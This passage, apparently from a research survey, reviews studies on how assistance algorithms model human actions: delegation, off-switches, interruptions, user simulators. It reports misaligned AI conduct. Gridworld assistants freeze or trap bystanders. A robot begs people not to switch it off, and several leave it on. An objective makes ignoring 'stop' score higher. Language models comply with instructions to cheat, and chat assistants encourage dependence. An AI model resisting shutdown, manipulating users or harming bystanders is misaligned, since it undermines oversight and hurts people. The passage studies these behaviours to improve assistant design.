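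The first version of the paper showed the problem on four example grids. In one, the assistant helped the user but cut off the bystander by blocking a hallway with a box. A later version, retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested 400 randomly generated layouts and added an assistant that infers the user's goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant acting at random.

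| What the assistant can do | Increases the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The harm took different forms. In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal. In another, the assistant left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there.

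An assistant that inferred the user's goal was no safer for bystanders than one that increased the user's empowerment, and it was much worse for them when it could freeze them. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats a bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the user's progress, and freezes the bystander to remove it. The empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random, which gives the empowerment assistant less reason to freeze them.

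These percentages apply only to the layouts the software generated, not to homes or hospitals. The software starts each user where boxes can trap them and keeps the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest path. The comparison with a random assistant also doesn't show how the bystander would have done without an assistant.

Yang and colleagues prove a general condition for this kind of harm. Suppose an assistant makes choices that help the user and hurt the bystander more often than the comparison assistant does. The bystander's total loss of empowerment is then at least

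(extra harmful choices) × (minimum loss from each) − (maximum gains from everything else).

The bystander is worse off if the total losses exceed the gains. For example, ten extra choices that each take away at least 0.2 bits remove at least 2 bits in total, which is more than gains of up to 1.5 bits. This condition explains how the losses add up, but it doesn't predict how often a trained assistant will make such choices.

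The proposed remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 further layouts. In 106 of them, the original assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment. Rewarding the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander's reward rose and the user's fell.

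This remedy requires an action list for every bystander, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic. A wrong list could also undo the benefit. If the assistant assumes that a visitor who uses a wheelchair can step over a box, leaving the box in the corridor won't lower its score.

### Actions missing from the list

None of these studies added or removed a human action and then retrained the same assistant, so they don't measure how much leaving out an action matters. The formulas do show how leaving one out would affect the assistant's reward.

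Suppose a person uses a lever to send a robot's tray left or right, choosing each equally often. One time in five, they also shout "stop", which should keep the tray where it is. Measuring influence under the person's actual behaviour, as ESR does, gives:

| Human actions counted | Robot obeys "stop" | Robot ignores "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| Lever | 0.8 bits | 1 bit |
| Lever and "stop" | 1.52 bits | 1 bit |

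If A is the listed action, M is the unlisted one and S′ is the later state, the person's total influence is

I(A, M; S′) = I(A; S′) + I(M; S′ | A).

Obeying "stop" adds 0.72 bits to the last term and takes 0.2 bits from the lever's term, because the lever has no effect whenever the tray stays still. If the designer counts only the lever, the assistant's objective includes this loss but leaves out the larger gain. In the example of the blocked study door, leaving out spoken orders made them worthless to the assistant. Here the omission is worse, because the assistant scores higher by ignoring "stop" than by obeying it.

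AvE and the assistants that Yang and colleagues tested estimate a person's influence by simulating moves from a list. The simulations don't include shouting "stop", so obeying that command doesn't change the score, and the assistant has no incentive to obey or resist it.

Listing every action doesn't solve the problem if some of them are useless, like the panel that only changes a lamp's colour. An assistant that maximises channel capacity may even give up every useful control to provide such actions. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person with a board of seven useless switches can flip one or none at each of three steps. That gives eight choices per step, or 9 bits in total. Helping the person reach any of four goals gives only 3.70 bits, so the assistant chooses the board, even though that blocks every goal.

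Random moves would flip the switches too, so AvE's estimate could have the same error. ESR should avoid this error if the person is pursuing a goal, because they would leave the switches alone and the switches would contribute 0 bits. But ESR would also assign almost no value to an emergency control that the person hardly ever uses.

Even a measure that includes communication can leave out some ways people respond to it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who either follows an AI system's advice or does what they would have done without it, and counts greater reliance on advice as a loss of control. The model leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and chooses a different way around it.

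## Experiments on how people speak, delegate and switch machines off

Assistance algorithms assume that people demonstrate, give instructions, hand over work and press stop buttons in particular ways. Researchers have observed people doing all four in experiments, usually for reasons unrelated to assistance algorithms. Only one of these experiments, a study of teaching, fed people's actions to an algorithm that infers goals, so we can only infer what the others imply for such algorithms.

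### Whether to read a demonstration as a message

Suppose a robot watches a person cross a park to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If walking on the grass is allowed, someone who only wants to get across is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but someone who wants to teach the robot will always take the grass, because only that shows it is allowed. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call the first person *literal* and the second *pedagogic*, and ask which of them a robot should expect.

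If the person takes the pavement, a robot that expects a literal person lowers its belief that the grass is allowed from one half to one third. A robot that expects a teacher lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. If the person wasn't thinking about the robot, the second robot has no good reason to be certain.

Milli and Dragan prove that expecting a teacher is the riskier assumption in any game with a shared payoff. Let H_T be a teaching person, H_L a literal person, and R_T and R_L the robots that expect them. The payoffs then rank as follows:

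U(H_T, R_T) ≥ U(H_T, R_L) ≥ U(H_L, R_L) ≥ U(H_L, R_T).

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot has the best policy for the person it expects. The middle one holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. A robot that wrongly expects a teacher therefore never does better than one that wrongly expects a literal person.

They then tested both robots on the recorded moves of 60 people from Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. Each person walked through grids to a goal worth 10 points. Tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the person 2 points. Only the person knew which colours were safe, so the robot had to work it out. Some people earned points only for their own moves. Others also earned the points scored by a learner who would watch their demonstration and then play in a different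 grid.

The robot that expected a teacher was significantly less accurate with people acting for themselves than the literal robot was with people trying to teach. The literal robot was even slightly more accurate than the other robot with people trying to teach, although that difference wasn't statistically significant.

One reason is that many people trying to teach didn't teach the way the model predicts. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people acting for themselves, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected a teacher fell by ten percentage points, to 90%. That would still have beaten the literal robot, so real people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

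A more realistic model, which mixed the two styles, predicted people's moves far better, but a robot using it was no better at inferring which colours were safe. Milli and Dragan give a small example of how a model can be better at predicting actions but worse at inferring goals. Three people have goal A, and two of them take action 1 while the other takes action 2. Six people have goal B, and two of them take action 2 while four take action 3. A model with exactly these frequencies predicts actions better than one that swaps the two figures for goal B. But the robot assumes that both goals are equally common, so when it sees action 2, the accurate model gives goal B a probability of only 50%. The swapped model gives it two thirds, which matches the data, because the model's error about behaviour happens to cancel the robot's error about how common the goals are.

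The teachers in this experiment believed they were teaching another person, and they might have taught a robot differently. They could also teach only by moving. The results support literal reading as the safer default when a designer doesn't know how people will behave, but that default can still fail badly. In the block-building example, a person couldn't correct a literal robot with either available move.

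### Choosing what to hand over

A model that includes delegation needs a rule for when people delegate, and an obvious one is that they hand over whatever the assistant does better. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, tested how well people follow this rule using 100 photographs, each with ten possible labels. The 449 participants earned 5 cents for every correct label, whether they or the AI chose it. Those who could delegate knew the AI's overall accuracy but couldn't see its answers.

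| Arrangement | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| Person can hand photographs to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI can hand photographs to the person | 87.0% |

In the last row, the AI handed over every photograph for which its confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. The researchers calculated this result afterwards, using the answers of 146 people who had labelled every photograph.

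If people had delegated exactly the photographs they would have got wrong, their accuracy could have risen by 18 percentage points, to about 90%. Delegation added only about 2 points, and that gain wasn't statistically significant.

A second experiment, with 453 people, looked for the reason. Participants rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. Without advice, they delegated 13% of the photographs and reached 74.8% accuracy. When the researchers advised them to delegate everything they rated below 4, they delegated 34% and reached 76.7%. When the software applied this rule automatically, accuracy was 77.5%, about the same as the AI working alone.

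People were willing to use the AI and tended to hand over the photographs that seemed hard, but they were poor judges of difficulty. Among photographs that fewer than 70% of people labelled correctly, people's certainty had no clear relationship with how hard the photograph was. In another experiment with 289 people, showing the correct answer and the AI's answer after each photograph did not significantly change accuracy or delegation.

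An algorithm that assumes people delegate wisely will therefore overestimate the value of a "you do it" button. These figures suggest that the button raises a person's capability from about 0.72 to 0.74, not to 0.90, on a human power metric where the goal is a correct label. The algorithm could also infer too much from which photographs a person labels instead of delegating, because keeping a hard one is weak evidence that they know the answer.

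Letting the AI choose which photographs to hand over to people worked much better, even when blurrier photographs cut the AI's own accuracy to 54%. Passing some of these to people raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. Fügener and colleagues acknowledge that this takes control away from people, since the AI decides who does what.

Labelling photographs is a narrow test of delegation, because each photograph has a right answer and the only reason to delegate is to get more labels right. But someone who asks a robot to start the washing probably knows how to do it and may be tired.

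How often people delegate also depends on the setting. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), participants handed an average of 41% of their decisions to a language model when the people they were dealing with couldn't tell. A delegation rate measured with photographs would predict that behaviour poorly.

### How the controls change what people ask for

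People may also want, or at least ask for, different things when a machine acts for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked 597 people to report ten private die rolls. Each report paid 1 cent for a one, 2 cents for a two and so on, so people could earn more by lying. The researchers randomly assigned them to report the rolls themselves or delegate the reports in one of three ways.

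| How people acted | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of examples for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, those in the delegation groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

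A human model fitted to people reporting their own rolls would predict that about 5% of people cheat. With the dial, about 85% asked for at least some cheating by the study's definition. People in the first study were assigned to groups at random, so the groups should have had similar values on average. But an algorithm that ignored the difference between the controls would infer that people who reported their own rolls cared a great deal about honesty and that most people who used the dial cared little.

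Köbis and colleagues suggest that the dial lets people profit from a lie without stating it explicitly, so they feel less dishonest. To represent this, a reward function has to score the person's action as well as the result. The assistance game allows that, but the formula that treats every signal as a choice scores only what the robot does. It would therefore give an explicit lie and a turn of the dial the same score if both led to the same report.

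The figures for the different controls aren't perfectly comparable, because any dial setting other than "maximize accuracy" counted as at least partial cheating, and someone might choose a middle setting without picturing a false report. Köbis and colleagues got similar results when they changed the labels on the dial.

The researchers also asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language. The writers said they had asked for some cheating in 25% of the instructions, close to the figure for explicit rules. There was no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. Independent raters, however, thought the writers had asked for cheating in 40% of the instructions. The writers may have understated what they wanted, or the raters may have misread them. An assistant that has only the written instructions faces the same uncertainty about what the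 writer wanted.

Another 975 people then carried out the instructions. Of those asked to cheat fully, about half refused, even though they earned more by complying. GPT-4 and three other language models of the time overwhelmingly complied unless the researchers added specific prohibitions. A human model based on how people instruct each other could therefore also mislead because people may expect the recipient to object to a bad order.

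*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found that people behaved less selfishly when they delegated in a game about a risk shared by a group. A designer correcting for the effects of delegation therefore can't assume that it always makes people more selfish.

### Switching off a robot that objects

In the simplest off-switch game, pressing the button takes no time or effort and always works, and the person's decision to press it depends only on whether the robot's plan is good. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) studied people using a real switch. Its 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with Nao, a small humanoid robot. A voice from a loudspeaker then told them, "If you would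 like to, you can switch off the robot." For about half of them, the robot begged them not to and said it was scared.

| | Robot stayed silent | Robot objected |
|---|---|---|
| People who left it on | 1 of 42 | 13 of 43 |
| Average time before others tried the button | 4.7 seconds | 10.0 seconds |

Of the 14 people who left the robot on, eight said they felt sorry for it, six said they didn't want to act against its will, and two said they were afraid of doing something wrong. People hesitated longest, for an average of 14.4 seconds, when the robot had been businesslike until it objected.

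The switch was also hard to use. A short press produced a status report, and people had to hold the button down to turn the robot off. Of the 71 people who tried, 35 needed more than one attempt, and 11 needed help from the experimenter. A robot that treated five seconds without a successful press as approval would have misread many of these people.

In the soup example, suppose the person never stops a good action but lets a bad one through as often as these participants left the robot on. Waiting is then worth 5.9 points if the robot stays silent and 4.8 if it objects. Both are well above the 2 points for acting at once, so a robot with accurate beliefs should still wait, and it has no reason to object. But a robot wrongly certain that nobody wants the soup would expect to gain by talking the person out of pressing the button. The off-switch game doesn't include this because the robot has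 no action for persuading anyone.

The experiment doesn't measure how often people would fail to stop a harmful action, since leaving Nao on did no damage. Participants also disagreed about whether the loudspeaker message was a request or a free choice. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, removed much of that ambiguity by telling 106 people at the start to switch the robot off at the end. When the time came, the robot asked them not to, and 33% left it on. This is close to the 30% in the earlier study, although the 2024 experiment had no comparison group whose robot stayed silent. People with more positive attitudes to robots were more likely to leave it on.

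People can find switching a robot off unpleasant even when it doesn't object. In *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 students sorted screws for about two minutes in front of an industrial robot arm that seemed to watch them. A researcher then asked them to switch it off to prevent overheating. For half the students, all the motors cut out at once, and 17 of these 20 described the movement negatively, often as dying. For the others, the arm slowly folded itself up before switching off, and three of the 20 described the movement negatively.

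The off-switch game gives stopping a value of 0. If pressing the button feels bad enough to lose the person half a point, they will allow any action that does less than half a point of harm. A gentler shutdown could reduce this loss, but it might also make people slower to press the button. Students who saw the arm fold up rated it as more lifelike and intelligent, and in a 2007 experiment that Őrsi and colleagues describe, people took almost three times as long to switch off a robot that had seemed intelligent and agreeable. Oberlender and Erel's students switched the arm off only once, so we don't know whether a gentler shutdown would make people quicker or slower to do it again.

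### Controls that people only think they have

People can also be wrong about which actions are available to them. In *Automation Confusion*, Cimolino, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied ten adults who had played little or no video gaming. Each played two games for about 15 minutes, using only the space bar while software controlled everything else. In a fighting game based on rock, paper, scissors, pressing the space bar selected a sword; otherwise, the software chose a bomb or a dart. In the other game, an explorer ran and jumped automatically, and pressing the space bar made him use whichever tool the software had selected, a whip, rope or bomb.

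Tutorials explained the controls, and symbols on the screen showed what the software was about to do. Nine of the ten players still became confused about how at least one game worked. Five believed at some point that they could make the explorer jump. One pressed the left or right side of the space bar to steer him. Another pressed "b" for "bomb", and when the software happened to choose the bomb, she took it as proof that the key worked.

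These mistakes would mislead an algorithm that inferred goals from the real controls. It would have to ignore the "b" or record it as doing nothing, and might conclude that the player was happy to let the software choose. One player pressed the space bar because she wanted the bomb and got the sword, which kept her from winning the round. The algorithm would take this as evidence that she preferred the sword, because it would interpret her choice using the real list of actions rather than the list she thought she had.

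Some players underestimated their control instead. One failed to get the weapons she wanted and decided that she couldn't control either fighter, but channel-capacity empowerment would still have counted her space bar in full. Another felt so uninvolved that she pressed the space bar constantly, which meant her presses gave almost no information about what she wanted at any moment.

Cimolino and colleagues studied ten players, too few to show how common such mistakes are, and chose people who were likely to find games difficult. They also kept asking players what they thought was happening, which may have changed how the players explored the controls. But similar mistakes occur with more familiar machines. The researchers cite survey data from 1998 in which 18% of people who used anti-lock brakes thought they had to pump the pedal to activate them, although the system pumps the brakes automatically.

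An algorithm could also infer what a person believes about the controls, just as the robot in the living room could be uncertain whether the person on the sofa was able to speak. The designer can also make those beliefs more accurate, for example by showing when a press has no effect. The fighting game gave no such sign, and one player who pressed the space bar after the software had already chosen the bomb concluded that she had chosen it herself.

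## What users of language-model assistants do, and what simulated users leave out

In a chat, a person can do little except type a message or stop replying. Laidlaw and colleagues' proposal to treat chat as an assistance game includes only these actions. But many language models now work as *agents*, which run commands, edit files and use websites, and people have more ways to control an agent:

| What the person does | What happens next | Can a typical simulated user do it? |
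|---|---|---|
| Sends a message | The assistant replies or changes course | Yes |
| Ends the conversation | The assistant gets no more messages | Yes, but many rarely do |
| Approves or rejects an action or plan | The agent goes ahead or doesn't | No |
| Turns on automatic approval | Later actions run without a request | No |
| Interrupts | The agent stops partway through | Rarely |
| Takes over | The person does the next step | Rarely |
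| Acts outside the chat | The assistant may never find out | No |

Someone who asks an agent to fix a bug might approve its first few commands, let the rest run, interrupt when it opens the wrong file, change one line by hand and close the window. A user model that counts only messages would include just the original request.

### Approving and interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, the agent asked permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

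Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic suggests that people stop checking every action and start watching for problems instead. Experienced users may also have moved on to harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions are unusually keen and may have worked differently from the start. The figures for automatic approval and interruption are separate averages, so they don't show whether the same people did both.

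When commands are approved automatically, a command that runs to the end is weak evidence that the user approves of it, because it shows only that nobody interrupted it.

Even a deliberate click may be weak evidence. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans they were shown. The company believes that many people approve commands without reading them, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to tell. If users would object to 5% of commands after reading them carefully, then by rejecting only 3% they let through at least two in five of the commands they would have stopped. But if they would object to only 3%, the same approval rate could come from people who read everything.

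In the new default mode, software checks each action and holds back those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Most other actions run without an approval request. The February figures come from a product with a different default, so a human model fitted to them would predict many approvals that users no longer give.

People still want to decide some things themselves. In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reason for intervening, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. Also, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

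### Interrupting for different reasons

In the off-switch game, stopping the robot is evidence that its plan is bad. Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions and found a wider range of reasons:

| Why the person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To correct the agent or give it missing technical information | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
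| They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| They had changed their requirements | 5% |

These are only the common reasons, and Claude inferred them from the records instead of asking the users. Still, they suggest that at least one in seven interruptions came from someone who was ready to continue without the agent. An algorithm that treated every interruption as criticism would misinterpret these users.

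How often people interrupt also depends on the agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and an agent that asked less might need more interruptions. Among Anthropic staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions can therefore mean either that people need to intervene less or that they have given up control.

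According to *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers also correct an agent's work by hand when a change is simple, doing it themselves is faster, or they expect further prompting to be inefficient. A manual fix can show the assistant what was wrong, as breaking a misplaced block does in Minecraft, but only if the assistant sees the edited file and can tell who changed it.

Users who take over a step from an agent don't always take back the whole task. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) measures how often people take control of an agent that uses websites, how many steps they do, when they do them, and whether they hand control back. Two people who do the same share of the steps can differ in whether they keep delegating. In a ten-step booking, for example, one person might take three steps to choose the seats and then return control, while another takes over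 at step eight and finishes alone.

### Handing over judgements

A person can also hand over a decision just by asking for advice and following it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that:

- they have inaccurate beliefs about reality;
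- they make value judgements that aren't true to their own values;
- they act in ways that conflict with those values.

Conversations rarely reveal a person's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, they looked for users who asked the assistant to make moral judgements or decide what they should do in their personal lives. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

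Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe problem, found in 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential for each of the other two problems was rarer, but still occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

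In some conversations, users asked the assistant to judge another person, and it called that person "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. In others, users asked for romantic messages, seemed to send them word for word, and then came back for more. Some of these conversations ran to more than 100 exchanges and included instructions such as waiting three or four hours before replying. A few users later regretted sending messages the assistant had written, and made comments like "it wasn't me".

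Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations, and had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048%. They found no clear cases of distorted value judgements. The true rates may be higher, because someone who regrets following advice may not come back to say so.

In separate feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. An assistant trained on immediate approval could therefore learn to encourage dependence. The ratings might also reflect a real wish to let somebody else decide.

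### Why counting actions gives a different answer

Some of the examples that Sharma and colleagues use to explain their definition separate it from measures of how much a person can do:

| Person | Available options | Situationally disempowered? |
|---|---|---|
| A prisoner who understands their situation and acts on their own values | Few | No |
| Someone who has an AI write a public comment that misstates their view | As many as before | Yes |
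| Someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but has GPS | About as many as before | No |

Channel-capacity empowerment would miss the problem in the second row, because the person could still have written their own comment. Effective empowerment depends on what people usually do, so it might detect a change. If someone sends every draft unaltered, anyone who has seen the draft can predict their action, and the score falls towards zero even if the drafts match exactly what the person thinks.

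The *delegation fraction* has the same limitation. It would record that the assistant wrote the comment, but not whether the comment was faithful to the person's views. Sharma and colleagues state that deferring to somebody isn't disempowering in itself.

Their definition is closer to what most people would worry about when an assistant writes their messages, but it is harder to turn into a training objective. A designer can count the buttons that work, but scoring disempowerment requires judging what is true and what the user values. In this study, a language model made those judgements from a single conversation.

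### A simulated user with a phone

Usage records show what people do with an existing assistant, but not how an assistant would behave if its training had included users who interrupt or leave. Researchers can make that comparison with simulated users by changing the actions available to them and running the same task again. The results depend on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones.

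*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates technical support for a phone company. The user has 15 tools for checking a simulated phone and 15 for changing it, such as switching airplane mode on or off. The agent has 13 tools for the company's records. On each turn, either the user or the agent uses a tool or sends a message. The agent can't see the phone, so it has to ask the user whether airplane mode is on. In the earlier τ-bench, the user could only send messages.

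The researchers compared this arrangement with one in which the agent had no user and controlled both sets of tools itself. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks when it had to guide the user, 18 percentage points less than when it worked alone. For o4-mini, the drop was 25 points. Both models date from April 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

Giving the user control of the phone explains only part of the drop. The agent working alone received a summary of the problem and a description of what would count as success, while an agent with a user had to discover much of this by asking. In a third arrangement, the agent received the full list of steps but still had to get the user to carry out some of them. Both models did better with the list than without it, so working out what to do was also part of the difficulty.

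Human reviewers found errors by the simulated user in 16% of the phone-support conversations, compared with 40% in a shopping task where the user had no tools. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the tools, which limit what the user can do and report the phone's real state. A real customer may have restarted the phone before calling, or may press something while the agent is still explaining. The simulated user's action space includes these actions, but the researchers designed the human model so that the user acts only when the agent asks.

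Interruptions can be similarly artificial. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests web agents by running a task to the end, replaying it, and inserting a new user message a fixed fraction of the way through. This makes it easier to compare agents fairly, but the timing doesn't depend on whether the agent has made a mistake. Developers in the survey gave agent mistakes as their main reason for intervening.

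### Simulated users who stay and agree

The usual way to simulate a user is to ask a language model to play one. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, found that models trained as assistants are bad at this, partly because they rarely end the conversation. The researchers therefore trained UserLM-8b on the user's side of about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations. It learned to write the user's next message or end the conversation, given a summary of what the user wanted and the conversation so far.

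One test measured how well simulated users could predict where real conversations had ended, using conversations outside UserLM-8b's training data. On F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a model misses endings or stops too early, UserLM-8b scored 63.5, GPT-4o mini 15.3 and GPT-4o 1.4. UserLM-8b learned when people leave, but its training data marked every ending the same way, whether the person had found an answer or given up.

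The choice of simulated user also changed how good an assistant seemed. GPT-4o scored 74.6% on maths and programming tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. UserLM-8b repeated itself more, left out more details and added demands of its own, such as a particular name for a function. Naous and colleagues regard the lower score as more realistic. But no real people did these tasks, so the experiment doesn't show which score is closer to what GPT-4o would get with real users.

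Two studies compared simulators with people, using τ-bench. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 real users with 31 simulators and concludes that the simulators made the tasks too easy and gave uniformly positive feedback. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulators made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks but too bad on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user moved an agent's success rate by up to nine points. A developer can't correct for these errors by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

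Newer models still make unusual users. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real conversations in which the assistant had clearly disagreed or agreed with the user's stated position. Huang then compared the user's actual reply with replies from simulators. The table shows how often the reply disputed what the assistant had said or insisted on the user's position:

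| Who replied | After the assistant disagreed | After the assistant agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (smaller sample) | 43.4% | 23.6% |

Luna objected as often when the assistant agreed with it as when the assistant disagreed. It reacted mostly to whether the assistant was right, and sometimes argued against the opinion it was supposed to hold. When the assistant disagreed with the user, Luna objected 48.8% of the time if the assistant was wrong and 21.1% if it was right. Real users objected 23.8% and 19.3% of the time in the same cases.

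This difference changes what an assistant should conclude from an objection. Suppose the assistant disagrees with the user and thinks there is a 50% chance that it is wrong. By these rates, an objection should raise that chance to 70% if it comes from Luna, but only to 55% if it comes from a real user. An assistant that learned from Luna could therefore give in too easily when real people argue with it. Language models judged both the objections and who was right, so the exact figures are uncertain.

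The comparison is also limited to users who replied. Real users were slightly more likely to leave after the assistant disagreed with them, while Luna was more likely to leave after the assistant agreed.

Catching such problems may require better tests of simulators. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes simulated users altered to give one agent more favourable feedback. The alteration changed the agents' scores and rankings, but three existing sets of tests failed to detect it.

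### Training an assistant on simulated people

A simulated user's habits matter more when an assistant learns from them. Training often rewards a language model for one reply at a time. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead score a reply by simulating how the conversation might continue. If h is the conversation so far, m the reply and g the user's goal, the reward is

MR(m | h, g) = E[R(h, m, f | g)],

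where f is a possible continuation and E is the average over continuations. The score R adds a measure of success at the task to a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, then subtracts a penalty for length. In the main training runs, the method simulated three continuations for each reply and looked two turns ahead.

GPT-4o mini played the user, with instructions to start with vague requests, make occasional mistakes and mention personal preferences. On each turn, it could write a message or end the chat. It couldn't edit the document or interrupt a long answer. A real writer who disliked one word could replace it, but the simulated writer had to ask the assistant to do it. Empower, the programming assistant that leaves decisions to the programmer, at least learned to work with someone who also types part of the program.

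On a separate test, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the model it was trained from. It also asked more often when the question was already clear, answering 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

Whether asking more questions helps depends partly on whether users stay to answer them. Suppose an immediate answer satisfies 60% of users, while asking first satisfies 90% of those who reply. The assistant should ask first if everyone replies, but answer immediately if more than a third of users leave when asked. An assistant trained with simulated users who almost always stay would learn to ask in both cases.

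Wu and colleagues also tested their assistant, CollabLLM, in a study of 201 people who wrote documents with one of three assistants. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. Training on simulated users can therefore help real users, even when the simulated users have only two actions.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, changed only the simulated user and kept the rest of the training the same. One assistant trained with a language model told to play a user. Another trained with a model that had learned from real users' messages. In a study of 283 people, participants compared replies from two assistants side by side:

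| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant |
|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing user, against the original assistant | 51% |
| Trained with the user model based on real messages, against the original assistant | 58% |
| Trained with the user model based on real messages, against the one trained with the role-playing user | 57% |

Training with the role-playing user added almost nothing to the assistant that these people valued. In simulation, that assistant scored 88.5 out of 100 with the role-playing user but 72.9 with the user model trained on real messages. The other assistant scored 88.7 with the role-playing user and 82.5 with the model trained on real messages. Using a larger language model to play the user didn't significantly improve the assistant, but using a larger user model trained on real messages did.

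Both kinds of simulated user could only send messages or end the conversation. The experiment therefore shows the effect of modeling users better without changing the actions available to them. It can't show what an assistant would learn from people who interrupt, take over or edit its work.

The studies with real people also restricted what users could do. Suh and colleagues required at least five turns of conversation, and Wu and colleagues at least eight. A participant who was tired of answering questions couldn't just close the window, as a user at home would.
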